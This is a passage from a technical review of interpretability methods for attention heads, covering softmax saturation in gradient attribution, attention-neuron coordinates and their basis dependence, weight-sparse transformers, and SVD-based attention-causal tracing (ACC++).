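$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k\neq j} \alpha_k\,(u_j - u_k).$$

If two positions share the weight equally and hold the same information, the differences are zero. Lowering either score moves weight to the other position, so the output changes only if both scores fall. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It resembles the compensation seen in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, except that it happens inside a single head. They found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset, although these counts also depend on thresholds they chose.

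### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to recompute the softmax. Kramár and colleagues do this in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching from gradients. They replace a query or key with its value on a contrasting prompt, compute the new attention weights exactly, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the two-position example, if the contrasting prompt makes the scores equal, the first weight falls by 0.49, and the method counts the whole change. Correcting all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

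However, the correction applies to a head's whole query or key. Kramár and colleagues analyse MLP neurons separately, and the gradient that reaches a neuron still passes through the softmax without this correction. For neurons they correct a different error, in which a neuron's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a small mistake in estimating one can make the total look negligible. The method would lose its speed if it recomputed the softmax for every neuron, head and destination, since a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

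*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring all heads with gradients, flagging the unreliable scores, and adding a second-order correction only to those. In the two-position example, a second-order term calculated at the original scores raises the credit from 0.045 to about 0.15, still less than a third of the true loss.

Integrated gradients can recover the full 0.49 if its averaging starts where the two scores are equal, because the average then includes gradients from the steep part of the softmax. The method requires extra backward passes, and its result depends on the starting point. If the averaging starts from scores that favour the second position by 4.6, the credit is 0.98.

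A fourth approach uses rules to propagate credit. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the half rule wherever two quantities are multiplied and uses a first-order approximation for the softmax. Jantsch and colleagues adopt this approximation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule amounts to multiplying each score by its gradient, so a saturated head passes almost no credit to its queries and keys.

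A problem with the half rule is that the credit it gives each input can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a model multiplies 2 and 3 first, the rule gives the three inputs credits of 6, 6 and 12, but if it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

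You et al. then compared AttnLRP with a simpler rule that sends credit only through the values. They masked one token at a time in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and correlated the effects with each method's token scores. On short movie-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for the values-only rule and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets, so a method that handles the softmax exactly in a small example can still fail on a whole model. These results suggest that approximating the softmax poorly can be worse than ignoring it, but they cover only one model and attribution to tokens rather than neurons.

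Edin and colleagues keep the derivative but calculate it as if attention were less concentrated. In the backward pass only, they divide the scores by 2 before the softmax. In the two-position example, this changes the weights from 0.99 and 0.01 to about 0.91 and 0.09. The product of the weights, which determines the derivative, rises from 0.0099 to about 0.083. The result approximates the effect of changing several scores together, which they concede is not always the right thing to measure.

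Their full method, GIM, also freezes the normalisation and halves credit at products. On a public benchmark of circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers, its average faithfulness score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. On a second measure, it performed about as well as integrated gradients. In tests on input tokens, removing the softmax change usually did less damage than removing the halving rule. The learned ranking by Arora and colleagues later outscored both GIM and AttnLRP.

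Another option is to measure how much a neuron's contributions to the pre-softmax scores differ between positions. A neuron that adds 4.6 to one score and 0 to another has a spread of 4.6 no matter how saturated the head is, and a neuron that raises all scores equally has a spread of 0. Measures of relative attention build on this idea. They don't measure the effect on the head's output, since a neuron may have a large spread between positions that hold the same information.

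### How well the credit works in practice

Jantsch and colleagues ranked heads and MLP neurons together by their scores. They measured the probability of the right answer as they zeroed more of the highest-ranked components, then as they kept more of those components and zeroed everything else. The overall result is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, and higher is better. It can exceed 100 because zeroing components that lower the answer's probability can raise that probability above its original value.

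For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the results were:

| Ranking method | Factual statements | Indirect object task |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads ranked by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

The method came first in eight of twelve comparisons across six models. It lost to the simple ranking of heads on the indirect object task in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-4B, and to attribution patching on both tasks in GPT-2 Large (191 against 231 on factual statements, and 112 against 142 on indirect objects). Jantsch and colleagues note that in GPT-2 Large their ranking restored the original probability with fewer components, and that attribution patching did better only in larger circuits.

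They also varied how a head's credit is divided between its three inputs. On the indirect object task, sending all of it through the values, which amounts to freezing attention, reduced the total from 87.7 to 29.1. This is good evidence that queries and keys carry credit worth tracing in a task that depends on where heads attend. However, changing the division between a neuron's two input directions from equal to 90:10 in favour of the gate raised the total to 153.4, so the ranking depends heavily on a choice that the model's arithmetic doesn't determine.

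The method gives every MLP neuron a score that includes its effects on queries and keys, but the evidence that these scores are right is limited. Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with exact patching only for heads, using 200 indirect object prompts. The correlation over all 1,024 heads was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. They report no such check for neurons, and the table shows that a ranking that covers only heads can get a high total.

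Each neuron's score sums its effects through all later heads. To find out whether the neuron influenced a particular head, an analyst would have to take the dot product with that head's query or key target before the method sums over heads. Every quantity needed is available after the backward pass, but the published results include only the totals.

Jantsch and colleagues trace contributions only as far as the logit because the model's final softmax also saturates when a prediction is confident. Their method therefore misses components that help the answer by suppressing its competitors. They also warn that its scores may be less reliable where several components act jointly, because it ignores second-order effects.

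### What "this neuron made the head attend here" means

A neuron changes an attention weight only by changing some scores relative to others, so a claim about its effect needs to name the competing positions. It also needs to state the baseline for the neuron's activation. In the sentences about secretaries and cars, a neuron that makes the verb position attend to the subject might fire equally on the singular and plural prompts. Patching its activation from one prompt to the other would then give it an attribution score of zero, even though replacing the activation with zero might stop the head from finding the subject. Kramár and colleagues noticed the same effect for whole heads, whose queries can look unimportant because the two prompts produce the same query.

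Methods that use no contrasting prompt still make a comparison. Multiplying a score by its gradient implicitly compares it with a score of zero. Scores of 4.6 and 0 at two positions produce the same attention weights as scores of 0 and −4.6, but the credit goes to whatever raised the first score in one case and to whatever lowered the second in the other.

A neuron's measured contribution also depends on which other neurons change. Suppose two neurons each supply half of the gap of 4.6. Removing either one reduces the output from 0.99 to 0.91, a loss of 0.08, while removing both loses 0.49. Each neuron therefore accounts for 0.08 if it is removed first and 0.41 if it is removed second, and integrated gradients gives each of them 0.245. Edin and colleagues compare this kind of case to a firing squad, where preventing one soldier from shooting doesn't save the prisoner. They conclude that whether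 to measure individual or joint effects depends on the causal question.

A more testable claim would be, "Replacing only this neuron's activation with its value on the prompt with different names reduces the head's attention weight on 'Alice' from 0.6 to 0.4 and moves most of the difference to 'Bob'."

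## Treating the coordinates inside a head as neurons

The methods so far treat a head as a single unit that connects MLP neurons or features. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) instead treats each entry of a head's value vector as a neuron. This is the most literal way to split a head into neurons. It takes little compute, but in ordinary models the split depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

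### Attention neurons

Like an MLP neuron, each entry has an input direction and an output direction. Row $k$ of $W_V$, written $w^V_k$ here, reads one number from each source position. Column $k$ of $W_O$, written $w^O_k$, is the direction in which the head writes that number. The head's output at destination $t$ is therefore

$$\text{output}(t) = \sum_k m_k\, w^O_k, \qquad m_k = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha(t,s)\,(w^V_k \cdot x_s).$$

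Yu and Ananiadou call each pair an attention neuron, and its coefficient $m_k$ corresponds to an MLP neuron's activation. Llama-7B has 128 attention neurons per head, for a total of 131,072, and 352,256 MLP neurons. GPT-2 Large has 46,080 attention neurons and 184,320 MLP neurons.

To score a unit that writes the vector $v$, they take the residual stream $h$ at the last position, just before the unit's layer, and compute

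$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h).$$

Here $p(w \mid h)$ is the probability that the model would give the answer $w$ if $h$ went straight to the output. The score uses the logarithm because of a test that moved from the initial residual stream to the final one in 60 equal steps. The log probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, while the plain probability rose mainly over the last 20, so a score based on the plain probability favours the deepest layers.

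They applied the score to 1,350 questions for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. The answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and the model always had the right answer among its top ten predictions. Different heads mattered most for different kinds of answer. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one kind reduced the probability of the right answer by 53.3% in GPT-2 Large and 48.2% in Llama-7B, but by less than 10% for unrelated kinds.

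They also zeroed the 200 highest-scoring head coordinates together with the 100 highest-scoring MLP neurons, chosen separately for each sentence. The probability of the right answer fell by at least 97% in both models, compared with 0.14% when they zeroed the same number of random units. Some coordinates look meaningful. In Llama-7B, for example, the output direction of coordinate 70 in head 12 of layer 23 promotes words such as "German", "Greek" and "Dutch".

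Yu and Ananiadou then searched for MLP neurons that activate these coordinates, which they call "query neurons". They scored each neuron by the dot product of its output with $w^V_k$, which measures what the neuron added to the value. The name is confusing because the score doesn't involve the head's query. Zeroing 1,000 of these neurons in the shallower layers reduced the probability by about 95% in both models, so the neurons matter. But their effect may not have gone through the selected coordinates, since they also feed later MLP layers and the queries and keys of later heads.

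The evidence for head coordinates is weaker than the evidence for MLP neurons. Yu and Ananiadou's score outperformed seven alternatives, but only at ranking MLP neurons. They report no ablation of head coordinates alone, and zeroing ten MLP neurons already reduced the probability in Llama-7B from 21.5% to 9.2%.

The coordinates' positive and negative scores also largely cancel. For questions about languages, the scores of Llama's head coordinates added up to 6.7, but the positive scores alone added up to 30.5. The top 200 coordinates' scores added up to 5.0, which is close to the total but only a sixth of the positive sum.

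Later papers have adopted the definition. In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) used it to transfer knowledge from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 7-billion one. In each selected attention layer, they kept the 4,096 highest-scoring of the larger model's 5,120 coordinates, then trained a small network to convert the corresponding weights for the smaller model. The transfer did not give consistent gains, which they attribute to structural differences between the models. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) repeat the definition of attention neurons but score and ablate only MLP neurons.

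### One head, many sets of coordinates

Take any invertible matrix $R$ with as many rows and columns as the value vector has entries. Replace $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$. Their product stays the same:

$$W_O R^{-1} R\, W_V = W_O W_V.$$

The head moves the same information, and the model gives the same output on every input. But each row of $R W_V$ is a mixture of the old rows, so the model now has different attention neurons.

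Consider a head with two coordinates whose value vector, after weighting by attention, is (1, 1). Its readout is (3, −1), meaning that each unit of the first coordinate adds 3 to the answer's logit and each unit of the second subtracts 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
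| **Original:** value | 1 | 1 | |
| readout | 3 | −1 | |
| share | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| **Rotated:** value | 1.41 | 0 | |
| readout | 1.41 | −2.83 | |
| share | 2 | 0 | 2 |

One attention neuron contributes negatively to the answer in the original coordinates, but after the rotation one neuron contributes the full 2 and the other contributes nothing. Other rotations can give the first coordinate any contribution between −1.24 and 3.24. If $R$ may also stretch and skew the axes, the two contributions can be any pair of numbers that add up to 2.

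The amount of cancellation and the number of coordinates that matter therefore depend partly on the choice of axes. For one prompt and one destination, an analyst can always choose axes so that the first one points along the head's value vector, and that single coordinate then carries the head's entire output.

Queries and keys have the same freedom. Replacing $W_K$ with $R W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(R^{-1})^\top W_Q$ leaves every attention score unchanged.

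Quantities that sum over all of a head's coordinates do not have this problem. Head loadings, QK attributions and the single-head product between two MLP neurons are examples, since they depend only on $W_O W_V$ or $W_Q^\top W_K$. The ranking of "query neurons" would also avoid the problem if it summed over all of a head's coordinates and weighted each by its readout. Yu and Ananiadou's version uses only the top 200 coordinates, so it depends on the choice of axes.

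### Why MLP neurons don't have this problem

An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's input separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs of 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −2.12, ReLU turns these into 0.71 and 0, and undoing the rotation gives 0.5 and 0.5. The result is different, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes, which makes the neurons a privileged basis. With ReLU, the only changes of basis that preserve what the layer computes are renumbering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive factor while dividing its output weights by the same factor. Neither changes what a neuron contributes.

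The privileged basis helps explain why Arora and colleagues could find circuits in MLP neurons that are as sparse as circuits of learned features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) strengthened the effect by training a small model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. Descriptions of this model's neurons, written by a language model, predicted when the neurons fire with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss (0.5 is chance). In 15 test examples, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction. Korznikov and colleagues use these neurons as a known answer for testing other interpretability methods, but they constrain only the MLP layers, so their model provides no known answer for heads.

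### Whether training or position fixes the axes

Training can treat the axes inside a head differently even if the architecture treats them alike. With plain gradient descent, rotating the starting weights rotates the final weights in the same way. This isn't true of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because it divides the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If two weights have gradients of 3 and −1, Adam's first step is along (1, −1). If the weights are first rotated by 45 degrees, the first step, translated back into the original coordinates, is along (1, 0).

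Adam can therefore favour particular axes. Trained transformers tend to have a few residual-stream coordinates with unusually large values, though little in the architecture distinguishes them from the others. But an axis that training favours need not represent a concept. The words promoted by coordinate 70 suggest that it represents one, but head 12 in layer 23 ranked first for languages, capitals and countries, so a random direction in the same head might also promote nationalities.

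To test whether the trained axes are special, one could apply a random rotation inside every head, rank the new coordinates, and ablate the top 200 again. If this did as much damage as ablating the original top 200, the trained axes would have no special status. Yu and Ananiadou compared their top coordinates with random ones from the same axes, which shows that the ranking is informative but not whether the axes are special.

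Zeroing a coordinate affects the model because it removes the contribution $w^O_k (w^V_k)^\top$ from the head's OV matrix, but removing the corresponding contribution for any other axis does too. In the two-coordinate example, zeroing the first coordinate lowers the total from 2 to −1, and zeroing the first rotated coordinate lowers it to 0. Both results are correct, so finding an effect can't show which axes are the model's own units.

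Rotary position embeddings restrict the choice of $R$ for queries and keys. They divide the entries into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. $R$ must commute with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 128 entries, $R$ has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384.

Each pair's contribution to the attention score is therefore well defined, but its division between the pair's two entries is not. The example with shares of 3 and −1 or 2 and 0 could be a single pair. A pair's rotation speed concerns the distance between tokens, so it doesn't by itself give the pair a meaning. The slowest pairs are also hardly distinct. In Llama-7B, the slowest pair turns by less than one degree over 100 tokens, so mixing it with its neighbours would change very little in a short text.

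Rotary embeddings don't act on the values, so the basis for the value coordinates that Yu and Ananiadou scored is still completely arbitrary. In GPT-2, which doesn't use rotary embeddings, the basis for the queries and keys is arbitrary too. An analyst can avoid choosing an arbitrary basis by deriving axes from $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$, which the change of basis $R$ doesn't affect.

### Training a model to have meaningful coordinates

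Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models whose head coordinates do have a special status (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Most of the weights in these models are zero, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero. Rotating a sparse matrix usually makes many more of its entries nonzero, so the constraint rules out almost every choice of $R$. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the query entries at each token and set the rest to zero, and they do the same for keys and values. Like ReLU, this operation acts on individual entries, so the architecture also fixes the axes.

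Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and zeroed the rest, lowering the number kept over the first half of training. Most of their models had 8 layers and 16 coordinates per head, because coordinates seemed to have clearer meanings in small heads.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of accuracy with every unit outside it held at its average activation. The units were MLP neurons, head coordinates, and the residual-stream entries that each layer reads or writes. An edge was a nonzero weight between two units. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) with a similar loss on general code.

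One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote, and a "quote type" neuron is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.
2. A head in layer 10 reads the quote detector through one key coordinate and the quote type through one value coordinate.
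3. The last token has a nearly constant query, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

For this task, the circuit identifies the head, the neuron that made it attend to the opening quote, and the neuron whose output the head changed, all of which a position-level edge leaves out.

The two neurons and two coordinates have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some of the units they found keep exactly the same meaning on ordinary code, but others don't.

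A harder task was deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A value coordinate in a layer 2 head detects opening brackets, and the head averages it over all earlier tokens to estimate the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 reads this average through one query coordinate and responds only if the average is large enough.

If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed this, and such lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The circuit's main units have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified account omits another 11 head coordinates and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without starting from the task.

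### The cost, and a bridge to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues couldn't scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit as unsolved. Much of the extra compute is needed because modern chips are built to multiply large dense blocks of numbers, and scattered weights leave most of that capacity unused.

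Gao and colleagues doubt that such sparse models will ever match the capabilities of frontier models, so they also tried to use one to explain a dense model. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its residual stream and the dense model's before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded accurate translation and good predictions from runs that start in one model and finish in the other.

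Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and applying the translated change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close a string with a single quote when it had opened with a double quote. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Both experiments changed entries of the residual stream. The bridges don't translate the queries, keys or values of individual heads, so they don't show what the dense model's head coordinates mean. A researcher could use the sparse model to guess what the dense heads do, but would still have to check whether the dense heads work the same way.

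### Follow-up work on weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. The circuits looked interpretable, but several didn't match what the model was doing. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about Rita with "she". In the full model, a head attends from the last token to the name. The extracted circuit contained none of this head's query or key coordinates, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value coordinates were active almost only on names. An analyst studying this circuit would have described those coordinates correctly but could not have explained where the head attends.

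Drori also used the search to look for a circuit that produces nonsense, with "is" following male names and "when" following female ones. The search found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 units.

Another task, similar to indirect object identification, always used one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by looking only at the wrong name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits got nearly all of them wrong. Drori replaced units left out of a circuit with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. Drori attributes the failures to the circuit search and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising.

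Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, and test the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, rules worked for 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those from Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% for Drori's dense model and 0.4% for a small Pythia model. In one example, a neuron that detects numbers had separate input weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

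This is evidence that the sparse models' axes matter on ordinary text as well as on hand-picked tasks. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights only from MLP layers and show one attention weight as an illustration, so their percentages don't cover the weights that feed queries, keys and values.

The level of sparsity may also affect which circuits researchers find. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varies it across models trained on steps of formal proofs, using five levels from fully dense to 90% zero weights. Even the sparsest of these models has about 100 times the proportion of nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so training pushes the coordinates in its heads much less strongly toward separate roles.

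## Finding the low-dimensional signals that drive attention

One way to avoid a head's arbitrary coordinates is to take axes from its QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella, computer scientists at Boston University, built a tracing method that uses these axes to look for the few directions in the residual stream that made a head attend where it did, and for the components that wrote in those directions.

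### Axes from the QK matrix

Singular value decomposition is a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For a head's QK matrix it gives

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

The vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length one in the residual stream at the destination, and the $v_k$ are their counterparts at the source. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength with which the head matches the two. Substituting this into the attention score gives

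$$\text{score}(t,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_t)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

In GPT-2 small, this sum has 64 terms no matter how many heads and neurons wrote to the two positions. The terms depend only on the QK matrix, so changing the head's coordinates doesn't affect them.

The signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ are still not fixed, because reversing both vectors leaves their term unchanged. The term therefore raises the score both when the two tokens lie along the directions and when they both lie against them, and these two cases may mean different things. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two orientations of each singular vector as separate features and has a language model describe each one.

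The directions must also be perpendicular, but the features behind a head's preferences may not be. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the heads had one preference for tokens that follow "Mary" and another for names of aunts and uncles. The decomposition gives each preference its own term if the features behind them are perpendicular on both the query and key sides and the preferences differ in strength. If the features overlap, each term mixes the two preferences.

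### A few terms make up most of a score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, examined these terms in GPT-2 small on 256 indirect object prompts, in cases where a head put more than half its attention weight on one source. Typically a few terms were large and positive, and the many others included both positive and negative values.

The method treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −1.2. The last four add up to −0.4, so they count as noise, and the signal consists of 5 and 3. With this rule, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three.

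Their explanation is that a head usually detects one kind of content at the destination and a matching kind at the source. When both are present, the terms for that match dominate. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) supports this with evidence that the singular vectors can line up with features that cause attention.

However, the noise rule makes scores look sparser than they are. If a score has terms of 5, 3 and −3, the rule discards both the 3 and the −3, although removing either alone would change the score by 3. It would discard a term like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that pushed heads away from the correct answer after a harmful prompt.

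*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) had already found that components write to low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read. Franco and Crovella note that that study used one or two singular vectors picked by hand in each case, whereas their own rule chooses them automatically for each prompt. This matters because they found that the relevant directions change with the input.

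### Relative attention

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turned this approach into a precise problem. Given a head that attends from one token to another, the task is to find the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

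The softmax makes this hard, because it doesn't divide into a sum over components. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the poster for the same paper, replace it with relative attention, the score of one source minus the average score of all the others:

$$\text{rel}(t,s) = \text{score}(t,s) - \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s' \le t,\; s' \ne s} \text{score}(t,s').$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, since it only adds and subtracts them with fixed coefficients. If the keys stay fixed, each score is linear in what the components wrote at the destination. Relative attention therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component and direction. A component that raises every score equally contributes nothing.

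Relative attention is also positive whenever the attention weight is above $1/t$, the share each source would get if the head spread its attention evenly. A weight above $1/t$ means that $e^{\text{score}(t,s)}$ exceeds the average of the other sources' exponentials, which is at least the exponential of those sources' average score. So if an analyst removes contributions until relative attention is zero, the weight can't be above $1/t$. The claim that the signals have a provable causal relationship to attention is based on this result. The proof applies only to one head's weight with everything else fixed, not to the model's answer.

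The converse doesn't hold. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the relative attention to the first source is 1.5 and its weight is 0.67. With scores of 1, 2 and −3, the relative attention is again 1.5, but the weight is only 0.27 because the second source has a higher score. Relative attention doesn't reflect this because it averages the scores of the other sources.

Franco and Crovella first find the smallest set of singular directions that accounts for the relative attention, then the smallest set of components whose outputs in those directions account for it. The subspaces spanned by these directions were consistently low-dimensional. Removing the signals in them affected task performance even though it hardly changed the residual stream. Franco and Crovella also found "control signals" that make a head put its attention weight on a default token. These signals lie on the source token in GPT-2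 and on the destination token in Google's Gemma-2 2B.

### What ACC++ changes

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, an improved version of attention-causal communication (ACC). It still needs only one forward pass, with no patching or trained replacement layers.

The earlier method chose directions and components separately. Suppose one head writes mainly along direction 1 and an MLP layer writes mainly along direction 2. Choosing both directions and both components also includes the small amounts that the head wrote along direction 2 and the MLP layer wrote along direction 1. ACC++ treats each component-direction pair as a separate candidate, so it can keep the two pairs that matter and drop the others.

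ACC++ also goes back to the real softmax. Let $c_{ij}$ be what candidate $i$ adds to the score of source $j$. The credit of candidate $i$ for the weight on source $s$ is

$$\text{credit}_i = \int_0^1 \alpha_s(r)\left(c_{is} - \sum_j \alpha_j(r)\, c_{ij}\right) dr,$$

where $\alpha(r)$ are the attention weights after multiplying all the scores by $r$. At $r=0$ the weights are equal, and at $r=1$ they are the real ones. This is integrated gradients with equal scores as the starting point, so the credits add up to the head's weight on $s$ minus $1/t$.

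The procedure then removes candidates in order of credit, recomputing the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect object task, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available sources, or about 0.16 for 16 tokens. Because removal continues until the weight falls below the threshold, two components that could each keep it above the threshold alone will both be in the result. But the search is greedy, so the result may not be the smallest possible set.

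Franco and colleagues run separate searches for the query and the key. On the key side, they remove a candidate from all source tokens at once, because a component can also increase attention to one token by lowering the scores of the others.

The resulting graphs for the indirect object task are much smaller. Each node is a component at particular tokens, so one head can appear as several nodes.

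| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Franco and colleagues report 50% to 90% fewer components. Across their eight combinations of task and model, the number of nodes fell by 38% to 93% and the number of edges by 50% to 99%. Part of this reduction may come from the stopping rule, since the earlier method removes contributions until the weight is at most $1/t$, while ACC++ stops at a higher weight. Even so, the smaller graphs matched published circuits about as well as the earlier ones, and most signals used a single direction.

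For models with rotary position embeddings, ACC++ moves the rotation out of the head and applies an equivalent transformation to the token vectors, so that one QK matrix works for all distances. This transformation depends on each token's absolute position, so adding ten tokens before a prompt can change how a score divides among the 64 or more directions, even when the queries and keys are otherwise the same and the score itself doesn't change. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem.

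### Different circuits for different prompts

ACC++ traces one prompt at a time, so Franco and colleagues could compare circuits between prompts. They treated each circuit as a set of edges labelled with directions and grouped the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to whether the indirect object comes before or after the other name. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the template.

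In GPT-2, much of the difference comes from the input to one name mover, head 9 in layer 9. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal on "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at "to", and the name mover matches the two. The texts that activated this signal most were largely code and technical writing, and one example was the "2" in "IRS-1 and IRS-2". When the indirect object is the first name in the pair, it can't be the second item, and the name mover relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

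Ge and colleagues had seen signs of a similar difference in their learned features, which included one for names after "and" when the name came second. The results of two quite different methods therefore support the idea that the same head can find a name in different ways. The details are less certain, because Franco and colleagues used one language model to write these descriptions and another to help pick out the most important paths.

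They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with how distantly related the languages are, at 0.88 in mGPT and 0.84 in Gemma-2 2B. However, each correlation is based on only six pairs of languages.

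### Whether people can read the signals

To describe a signal, Franco and colleagues pair its direction at one end of the attention link with the direction at the other end that the head matches most strongly. They search 10,000 texts for the token pairs that best fit these two directions, and a language model writes a short description from the top 40. A second model judges whether the description fits each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones.

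Franco and colleagues did this for over 50,000 signals from 100 indirect object prompts per model. The median accuracy was 0.70 in GPT-2 small, 0.65 in Pythia-160M and 0.60 in Gemma-2 2B. Guessing would give 0.5, and features from sparse autoencoders score 0.76. The description did significantly better on top examples than on random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. They acknowledge that this test separates signal from noise but doesn't establish that a description is good.

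The sign problem may explain some of the failures. The search ranks pairs of tokens by a product that is also large when both tokens point opposite to the signal, so the top 40 examples could mix two unrelated patterns.

### Starting from a known feature

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Andrew Lee, Yonatan Belinkov, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, presents a method that starts with a feature the researcher chooses, such as "belongs to the category the question asks about", and finds where the head represents it in its queries and keys.

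For each query $q$, the researcher collects a key $k^+$ that matches it on the feature and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The method then computes

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\, (k^+)^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\, (k^-)^\top\right],$$

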